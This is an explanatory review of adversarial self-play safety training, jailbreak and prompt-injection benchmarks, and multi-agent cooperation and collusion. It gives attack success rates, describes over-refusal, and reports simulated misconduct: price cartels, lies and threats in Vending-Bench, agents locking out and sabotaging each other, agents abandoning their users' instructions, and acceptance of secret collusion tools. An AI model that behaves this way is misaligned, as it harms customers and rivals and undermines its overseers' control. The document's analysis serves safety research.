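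This result is stronger than the 60% in the example because it assumes a defence that stops every attack. Refusing everything is such a defence, but it makes the model useless, so the actual training also penalises refusals of benign prompts. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat this penalty as a rule that the defender must not refuse benign prompts, and state that the guarantee carries over unchanged. However, the proof falls back on refusing everything, which breaks that rule. The proof would need a defender that can always tell harmful prompts from benign ones and refuses only the harmful ones, but the attacker is trained to make the two hard to tell apart.

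Even in the simplified game, the guarantee has three conditions:

- Training must have reached the equilibrium. The theorem describes what holds there and does not show that training will arrive. Liu, Jiang and colleagues call reaching it exactly "challenging in practice".
- The judge must score correctly. If it labels a harmful response as safe, the defender can be in equilibrium and still give that response.
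- The attacker's options must include the real attacks. A model that trains against readable English prompts has no guarantee against other kinds of input.

Jaques presents the game as a step towards a provably safe model, and makes the guarantee conditional on reaching the equilibrium.

### How much self-play helped

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including a Llama model with its safety training removed. The table gives results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. The attack columns show how often the model responded harmfully to disguised harmful prompts from two standard test sets. The next column shows how often it answered benign prompts that looked suspicious, and the last shows how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a stronger model.

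| Training | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Harmful, HarmBench | Benign prompts answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |

Self-play alone gave the lowest attack figures in the table but made the model's ordinary answers much worse. Adding examples of ordinary conversation restored their quality but lost part of the safety gain.

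The second row is the most important comparison for judging co-training, because that defender trained on prompts that did not adapt to it. On WildJailbreak, self-play beat this baseline for all five models. On HarmBench, the advantage was small or absent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model responded harmfully to 16.1% of prompts after self-play and 15.9% after training on fixed attacks, and the ordinary Llama model to 14.4% and 13.7%. The seed prompts in training came from the WildJailbreak collection, so the WildJailbreak test probably resembled the training more closely than HarmBench did.

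In her talk, Jaques reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and only 5% more refusals. The 95% matches the Llama model's result on plain harmful requests in one test, where harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The same model still responded harmfully to 21.4% of disguised WildJailbreak prompts, down from 67.5%. The share of suspicious-looking benign prompts it answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, close to Jaques's 5% figure.

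The defenders did less well against an attacker that planned ahead over several turns of conversation. In a test with 50 harmful requests, this attacker succeeded on 76% against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% after self-play. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

### Separate models with their own rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) objected to two parts of the self-play design. Their method, AdvGame, instead uses separate models for the attacker and defender, whose rewards don't add up to zero.

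The AdvGame paper argues against zero-sum rewards because an attacker that scores whenever the defender does badly can succeed by confusing the defender into writing nonsense. This is much easier than getting a harmful answer, and a defender trained against such an attacker learns little about real attacks. In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful prompt if the defender complies, and on a benign prompt if the defender avoids answering. A nonsense response does neither well, so the attacker gains little by causing one.

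Each round begins with a seed prompt, which the attacker rewrites in two ways. A judge discards rewrites that change the seed's purpose. The defender answers each remaining rewrite twice, and the judge picks the better answer of each pair. This is the more helpful answer if the seed is benign, and the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information if the seed is harmful, since Paulus and colleagues prefer this to a flat refusal. The judge then decides which rewrite was the better attack by comparing the answers it picked for each. It sees only the seed and the answers, so the attacker can't win by writing a prompt that misleads the judge.

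Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are more reliable at judging which of two answers is better than at scoring each one. When the researchers switched to individual scores, the training curves appeared to improve, but the model did worse on separate tests of both safety and usefulness. The second condition of the guarantee had failed, probably because the models had learned to exploit the judge.

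AdvGame has a unique equilibrium in an idealised version where training can set the probability of every response freely. That equilibrium is not perfectly safe, because training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The defender's best policy under this penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. Every response that the original model could give keeps some probability. For example, suppose the original model gives an unsafe response half the time, and safe responses score 0.5 higher. At β = 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues used, the unsafe response would still appear about 0.7% of the time.

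The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. In the PAIR attack, a model revises its prompt after each reply. The GCG attack produces unreadable text. All columns except the last give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | PAIR | GCG | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 69.6 | 31.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
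| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 16.8 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with comparisons | 8.5 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with scores | 22.3 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 93.6 |
| Llama, original | 58.6 | 25.0 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 14.9 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama, AdvGame with comparisons | 6.4 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama, AdvGame with scores | 1.5 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 45.6 |

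When trained with comparisons, AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam on readable attacks, including PAIR, which adapts to its target. It had no clear advantage on GCG. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately kept unreadable attacks out of training because they thought a separate filter should catch them, so GCG corresponds to the third attack in the worked example. General knowledge barely changed in either model. On a test of answers to difficult requests, Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama's from 33.6 to 41.0. However, the models refused more often, particularly Llama, which answered only about 70% of the benign prompts that looked suspicious.

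### Should attacker and defender share a model?

Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. They also warn that updates for one role can interfere with the other, so the defender may pick up the attacker's habits or the attacker may become too cautious to attack. They had some reason to worry about caution. The safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks at all, so they used a version without safety training as the attacker.

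A model trained through self-play can plausibly learn to attack without giving more harmful answers, because writing a deceptive question is a different skill from answering it, and the judge penalises only harmful answers. Self-RedTeam's models became safer on nearly every test even though they practised attacking throughout, and their attacks stayed varied. These results do not show what happens if a user persuades the released model to take up the attacker's role again. If the attacker is a separate model, the developer can keep it private.

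Comparing the two methods can't settle the argument, because AdvGame also changes the rewards, the type of judge, the training algorithm and the desired response to harmful prompts. The version of AdvGame that scores answers individually, instead of comparing them in pairs, is closest to Self-RedTeam. On Qwen, that version did only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench (14.9% against 16.8%), but still did much better on WildJailbreak and PAIR. On Llama, it stopped far more attacks but answered many fewer benign prompts. A good part of AdvGame's advantage therefore probably comes from comparing answers in pairs.

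The methods also used different amounts of compute. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four of the same type. Paulus and colleagues also trained the Self-RedTeam version of Llama themselves from the public code. It answered 72.8% of benign prompts in their tests, against the 93.6% that Liu, Jiang and colleagues report for their own version with ordinary examples, so the baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. A fair test would vary only whether the two roles share a model.

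### Attackers inside a group of agents

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame train a single defender that answers a single prompt. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained groups of three agents, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Before the main training, the researchers trained the attackers on about 4,000 examples so that the initial attacks would not be trivial. The attackers then kept rewriting harmful prompts while the defenders learned both to resist them and to solve mathematics problems. Attackers and defenders did not share parameters.

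A defender gains or loses one point for safety, and another depending on whether it gets its task right. In the first half of training, safety has a weight of 1 and the task a weight of 0.5. In the second half, the weights swap. If an agent's own response and the group's output are equally safe, the rewards, excluding a small one for format, are as follows:

| Response | First half | Second half |
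|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe but wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |

By the end, an agent earns more reward for succeeding unsafely than for failing honestly. The forbidden folder example had the same problem, but here the developer has written it into the reward. The trained agents still did fairly well in safety tests, perhaps because they could usually be both safe and correct.

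Pan and colleagues assign credit by calculating each defender's advantage, which is its own reward in an attempt minus the defenders' average. If two agents receive 1.5 and a third receives −0.5 for an unsafe response, the average is about 0.83, so the first two have an advantage of 0.67 and the third −1.33. Unlike a single team score, this identifies the unsafe agent even if the group's result was good. But if all three make the same unsafe mistake, the published formula gives each an advantage of zero, so the group learns nothing from it. Other agents are least likely to catch correlated failures like this.

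The researchers tested three kinds of attack: turning one agent malicious, inserting harmful text into messages between agents, and tampering with the user's instructions. They compared their method with agents that checked their own inputs and with an inspector agent that checked every message. The table covers 7-billion-parameter models in a fully connected group. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of runs with a harmful final result, and the second is the contagion rate, the percentage of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. The last two columns come from tests on science questions.

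| Defence | Malicious agent | Altered messages | Altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 / 43.1 | 31.3 / 43.7 | 29.3 / 49.0 |
| Agents check their own inputs | 0.0 / 22.3 | 22.7 / 37.5 | 33.8 / 50.4 |
| Inspector agent | 3.0 / 17.8 | 5.6 / 29.5 | 16.6 / 37.6 |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 0.0 / 2.6 | 7.1 / 29.5 | 11.1 / 28.5 |

AdvEvo-MARL did about as well as the inspector overall, without adding an agent that an attacker could compromise. It nearly eliminated unsafe behaviour when the attack came from a malicious agent. When messages were altered, 29.5% of agents still behaved unsafely at some point, although only 7.1% of runs ended in a harmful result. Unsafe behaviour during a run matters even if the final answer is safe, because an agent in a system with credentials may already have deleted a file or sent an email. Pan and colleagues write that the goal for their models is to keep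 contagion below 35% in every setting, but their results include rates as high as 50.4%.

The benefit of co-training also depended on the attack. A malicious agent's success rate was about 12% lower against defenders that trained with evolving attackers than against defenders that trained on a fixed set of prompts. For the other two attacks, the improvement was marginal. Training lowered the smaller models' task accuracy by at most 3%, while the larger models did slightly better on every task after training. The study did not measure how often agents refused legitimate requests that looked suspicious.

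### Repetitive attacks and blanket refusals

If only the attacker learns, it tends to find one weakness and keep using it. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, where the defender also learns, no tactic made up more than 30%. The attacker trained against the fixed defender still had a high success rate, so a developer who looked only at that number could think the testing was thorough. That attacker also stopped following the rules of the exercise, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's original purpose.

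If training gives the defender too little incentive to be useful, it learns to refuse harmless requests too. One of the methods that Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested for comparison almost eliminated harmful responses from the Llama model, but the share of ordinary harmless questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Their own method had a milder version of this problem when they removed the private reasoning. Llama gave harmful responses to only 2.4% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, but it answered only 52.8% of the benign ones. A low rate of harmful responses means little unless the developer also reports how often the model answers benign requests.

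### Attackers that learn from each reply

Many safety tests use a fixed list of attacks that developers wrote or generated before choosing the model to test. A real attacker can read the model's reply and try a different attack. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the difference with 21 scenarios in which a model has a job, such as reviewing expenses or summarising a meeting, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts afresh each round.

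Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each pairing played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests.

| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues report a similar range, 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, in the version of the abstract listed by the ICML 2026 conference. A broader definition of success, which also counts protected information that a model repeats while refusing, raises the number of successful attacks in the newer version from 108 to 152.

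Extra attempts alone could explain much of the increase, since 15 independent tries at 1% each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none, so most of the success in those scenarios came from learning from the replies.

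Remembering earlier rounds helped defenders too, reducing the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. In multi-agent systems, however, subagents often start each job with an empty context. An attacker who can make an orchestrator start new subagents may therefore face a defender each time that remembers no earlier attacks.

Reusing successful attacks is a poor substitute for using an attacker that adapts. Jain and colleagues saved the attack texts from 62 contests that the attacker had won and resent them unchanged. The texts succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. A developer who tested a new model on attacks saved from an old one could easily conclude that the new model was much safer.

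A single average also hides where a model is weak. In larger follow-up tests, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, against 3 of 60 for Gemini. But they got Gemini to accept a paper because of a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60, and never succeeded with Claude. If two such models worked together and readily followed each other's requests, an attacker could target whichever was more vulnerable to each kind of attack.

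None of the three defenders was trained with Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or AdvEvo-MARL, so the benchmark does not measure how well those methods work. It does show that those methods' results on fixed test sets probably understate what a patient attacker could do.

### Users, peers and tool outputs

An attack can reach an agent through its user, a peer or a tool, and the methods and tests cover these routes unevenly.

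| Work | User's prompt | Peer's message | Document or tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Trained and tested | No | No |
| AdvGame | Trained and tested | No | No |
| AdvEvo-MARL | Trained and tested | Tested | No |
| Adaptive Adversaries | Tested | No | Tested as text, without working tools |

Training that works against one route of attack may not work against another. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the request itself is harmful, and a judge can recognize this from the prompt and response alone. But a peer's request to send out the customer list could relay the company's wishes or a stranger's instruction in identical words. A judge that sees only the message and the reply can't score the agent correctly, so training would fail the second condition of the guarantee from the start.

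A model can refuse a harmful request from its user and stop, but an agent that finds a malicious instruction in a document should usually ignore it and finish its original job. If training rewards refusal in both cases, an attacker could stop the work of a whole team of agents by planting one suspicious sentence.

Jain and colleagues found that telling models about the source of a text helps them resist some attacks. They added a paragraph advising defenders to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Two attacks based on false authority went from 23 successes in 90 contests to none. The attack on the previous user's secret succeeded 18 times out of 45 both with and without the paragraph.

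Training can also place attacks where they would appear when agents work together. *Evo-MARL* (2025), a predecessor of AdvEvo-MARL, inserted attack text into each successive agent's response, so the next agent had to handle it as part of another agent's message. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also cite a method by Wang and colleagues that trains agents against prompt injection with a population of attackers.

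A developer training agents that hold credentials would also need to give the judge a record of where each request came from, what the requester was allowed to do, and which actions the agent took. The training would need to include honest peers that make unusual but legitimate requests, because otherwise an agent could earn a perfect score by rejecting every request from a peer. Self-RedTeam includes benign prompts for the same reason.

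## Training agents with rival or partly shared goals

Zero-sum training prepares an agent for an opponent that gains only when the agent fails. Agents that work for different companies usually have mixed motives instead. Developers can train them in such situations to cooperate while still looking after their own principals' interests, but an agent that can sustain cooperation with a rival can also sustain a cartel.

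### When cooperation pays

The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, agents A and B choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B play only once, A earns more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

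Repetition allows each agent to punish the other. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for ever. With γ as the discount on later rewards, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the condition is

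γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4. The discount factor can also represent the chance of another round, so an agent that expects never to meet its peer again has little reason to cooperate.

The condition shows when cooperation can last, but not whether agents will learn it. If both agents always defect, neither can gain by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium at every value of γ.

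### The same condition for a cartel

Suppose A and B sell the same product. If both keep their prices high, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 5, while its rival earns nothing. If both cut their prices, each earns 1. These are the payoffs in the table above, so the cartel holds under the same condition, γ ≥ 0.5. Here "cooperating" means overcharging, and neither agent's reward includes the customers' loss, just as neither included the outside team's loss in the deployment-key example.

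Measures that support honest cooperation, such as public prices and reliable records, can also support a cartel, because they help agents notice defection sooner. If B takes k rounds to notice that A has defected, A collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition for sustaining cooperation becomes γᵏ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor γ must therefore be at least 0.5 if B notices after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.87 after five.

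A cartel is harder to sustain with more sellers. Suppose n sellers split a profit equally, a seller that undercuts the others could take all of it for one round, and the price war that followed would leave no profit for anyone. The cartel can then last only if the discount factor γ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight.

Learning algorithms can come to collude without being instructed to. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) cites research, including a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms trained with reinforcement learning did so in simulated markets.

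### Training against varied opponents

Agents that learn separately often settle into mutual defection even when both would do better by cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) tried training each agent against many kinds of opponent. They used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The minimum discount factor for sustaining cooperation is again (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, and one of their two learning methods used 0.99, well above that threshold.

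Each game lasted 100 rounds. In theory, players who know which round is last have a reason to defect in it, and therefore in each round before it, but Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent chosen at random. Each fixed opponent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learning agent had to infer from its opponent's moves which kind of opponent it faced.

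With this mixture, learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both learning methods. They ended up defecting when the researchers either removed the fixed opponents or kept the mixture but identified the opponent at the start of each game. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent which has to discover its opponent's strategy learns to adapt during the game, and that its opponent can then influence how it behaves.

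Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns. Some earlier methods calculated how an agent's actions would change its opponent's next training update, which required assumptions about how the opponent learned. Others treated many of the opponent's updates as one long game, which required one agent to learn more slowly than the other. Weis and colleagues avoided both requirements because their agents adapted within each game as well as between games.

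Shaping often starts as extortion. In the 5, 3, 1 game, suppose A never resumes cooperation after both have defected, but cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds if B always cooperates. B ends up with 1 per round if it always defects. If it always cooperates, it averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.9, while A averages about 3.7. If B seeks the higher payoff, it therefore learns to cooperate, even though A earns more.

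The researchers tested this explanation in stages. They trained an agent against fixed opponents until it adapted well, froze it, and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to extort it, and under one learning method earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. They then trained two extorting agents against each other. Each rewarded the other for giving way, and both moved towards cooperation.

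The frozen agent points to a risk for deployed language models, which normally keep the same parameters but adapt to the conversation. A peer that recognises how a model adapts might be able to extract concessions from it. Weis and colleagues did not test language models, however. They used small networks and a single game with two players and two actions. Under one learning method, some pairs of extorting agents began to cooperate but later went back to defecting. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents under the other method, they also changed its initial training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the opponents.

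Alexander Meulemans, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as Group Relative Policy Optimization, by training agents with partners that differ in their prompts, parameters or policies. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it goes well beyond the experiment. A two-player prisoner's dilemma also has no third parties, such as customers, so it can't show whether agents trained this way would cooperate at someone else's expense.

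### Hazards of each kind of training

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists different hazards for different kinds of multi-agent training.

| Training | What the agent gains from | Expected hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | The team's success | Deference to other agents, collusion on a large scale, messages that people find hard to monitor |
| Relative contribution | Appearing to contribute more than its peers | Free-riding, false claims of credit, concealment of work |
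| Competitive | Doing well against rivals | Conflict, attempts to gain power over others, exploitation, resistance to correction |

OpenAI's account of its subagent training supports part of the table's top row. The middle row is a prediction. Anderson says public information shows developers training subagents, but not yet more complex arrangements.

To calculate the incentives behind that prediction, suppose A and B normally produce 6 and 4 units of useful work, and a judge divides the reward in proportion to the work it credits to each. The table compares a fixed reward of 10 with a reward equal to the team's total output, assuming the judge accepts A's claims.

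| What A does | Team output | Units credited to A | A's share of a fixed 10 | A's share if reward equals output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claims 2 of B's units | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hides a method, so B produces only 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Produces 1 unit and claims 3 of B's | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

With a fixed reward, all three kinds of misconduct leave an agent better off than honest work does. Tying the reward to output removes the gain from holding B back. It also makes free-riding less attractive, although A would still choose to free-ride if each unit of effort reduced its payoff by more than 0.4. The gain from false claims stays the same, because they don't change the output.

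Anderson gives the example of automated research in which every agent can see the others' contributions. If the trainer reinforces whichever attempts appear to contribute most, agents may learn to disguise their work so that nobody else can take credit for it. An exact difference reward would give no credit for a false claim, but it needs extra runs, and a developer who replaces those runs with a judge's estimate brings the problem back.

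Adding another model to catch false claims may not help for long. As Anderson points out, if misconduct still raises the reward whenever the grader misses it, training reinforces subtler forms of it. Agents might even learn to work together to hide it from the grader.

### Claude's conduct in Vending-Bench Arena

The best-known evidence about competitive training comes from Vending-Bench, a business simulation run by Andon Labs. TechFeed reports that in the single-agent version, a model receives $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and only its final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

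Anderson reports that after Anthropic began training Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed this training together with business-specific training. Anthropic left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behaviours disappeared.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 contains results that fit this account. The model was much more honest than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, when working as an agent, but it was somewhat less robust in several agentic settings, including to prompt injection. Anthropic says its safeguards close the robustness gap in practice.

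Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than before. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then went ahead and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they broke an agreement.

Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and paid about twice as much when it negotiated. Some of its poor performance probably came from the length of its reasoning. At the highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its records more often and probably forgot more. It did much better at a lower setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

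Similar conduct occurred before Opus 4.7 and after Opus 4.8. Futurism reported on a price cartel that Opus 4.6 formed in the Arena, and some of the deception returned in later models. The models below are in order of release.

| Model | Conduct in Andon Labs' simulations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Price cartels and deception |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deception and power-seeking |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less frequent price-fixing, threats of price wars |
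| Claude Fable 5 | Price-fixing, a lie to a supplier, a plan to make a rival dependent on it |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented supplier bids, broken agreements with rivals, ignored refund complaints |

The account of Fable 5 comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which also reports price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic describes the conduct of Opus 5. The model's record average balance of $11,182 came from the single-agent test, according to TechFeed. In an Arena round on 24 July, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

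Removing a suspected cause and seeing the behaviour decline is better evidence than comparing unrelated models. But it doesn't show that training against adversarial agents was the cause, because Anthropic removed the business training at the same time and a new model version usually differs from the previous one in other ways. The later models don't settle the matter either, because their significance depends on whether Anthropic restored the suspect training. If it did, their conduct supports the original explanation. If it didn't, something else can produce the same conduct.

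To isolate the cause, researchers would need to train four otherwise identical versions of one model, one with both components, one with neither, and two with a different single component each. All four would need the same instructions, because the Vending-Bench instruction to maximise the model's money presumably contributes to the misconduct in every version.

Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. Andon Labs judged that when it declined to collude, it usually did so for fear of a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect a belief that the simulation punishes collusion, and might not carry over to a real market.

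A model can behave well with its users and still treat competitors badly, so general alignment scores are a poor guide to how it treats competitors. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model, but Andon Labs had seen Mythos Preview engage in the same deceptive and power-seeking practices as Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

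Instructions can create conflict between agents without competitive training. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of a Claude model the same Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. The program ran on a shared machine, and at first none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

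All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. Agents stopped one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and deployed harmful code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force, in which one agent locked the others out
- Passivity, in which all but one gave up
- Truce, in which all three agreed on a way to stop
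- No settlement within the four hours

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Mythos 5 was sometimes aggressive despite its high truce rate. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others and later reversed this to make peace. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not reliably make agents more considerate, and can let them act forcefully sooner. On a live system, even a temporary lockout could interrupt a service that other people rely on.

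The agents' access mattered as much as their attitudes. In the deployment-key example, A had a reason to lock B out at w = 0 if that helped A finish its own work. The migration agents were in a similar position, because only one of them could fulfil its instructions and they had enough control of the shared machine to remove each other. Separate, limited permissions would have prevented many of the lockouts, but the agents would still have disagreed.

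In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict peacefully by agreeing to test the three versions of the program and let the fastest win. The agent working in Rust favoured measures that looked neutral but would probably suit Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to appear to be choosing a metric for its own advantage. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents made a decision that their principals should probably have made.

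None of this shows the effects of competitive training, because the incompatible instructions caused the conflict and the models came from different generations that may differ in many ways. Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they failed to consider the other agents' goals, but it did not test that explanation by changing their training.

### Collusion through a public price list

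Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

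Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition, but that price would be close to 10. Copies of one model may also choose the same price without any agreement. A cartel differs in that its members keep prices well above cost because they expect retaliation if they cut them. A public price list helps them by revealing any cut immediately, which corresponds to the shortest delay in the cartel condition.

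Closing private channels between agents prevents explicit agreements but may leave prices high. An operator could check for collusion by comparing the agents' prices with their costs, or by testing what happens when one agent undercuts the rest. If the others retaliate and then return to the old price, collusion is a more likely explanation than coincidence.

The same tendency to act alike can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced their total reward.

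### Offers of a secret alliance

The pricing agents found their own way to collude, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz studied whether an agent would accept one that someone offered it. They tested twelve models in a bluffing card game and in a contest to collect apples while keeping a shared river clean, each with four players.

Each model was offered a secret tool, either a private channel to one other player or a set of private hints. The usual offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner agreed.

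Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the researchers described the tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of trials and the hints in 90%, while Claude accepted the channel in 100% and the hints in 49%.

Newer models were also sensitive to the wording. The table gives the percentage of offers each accepted, with 50 trials per figure.

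| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Zeng and Rudzicz count every acceptance as a failure, which is harsh when the offer is neutral. A player in a bluffing game could reasonably think that a private channel offered by the game's designer is part of the rules. Accepting a tool described as unfair in the offer is harder to excuse. The neutral offers matter for security mainly because an attacker has no reason to label a harmful tool honestly.

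Instructions again strongly affected some models. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. The rates for the eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did not change. The researchers used finished models without further training, so these results don't show which part of a model's training led it to collude.

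The researchers ran full games with four small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to see how agents used the tools. After two players in the card game gained a private channel, they challenged other players' claims in 30.7% of cases, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The other players did not know about the alliance.

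A partner's refusal could prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every unfair offer, but only 30% of its attempts to set up a channel and 3% of its attempts to share hints succeeded. It often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude always refused. Mixing models can therefore limit collusion, as long as the agents can't look for a more willing partner.

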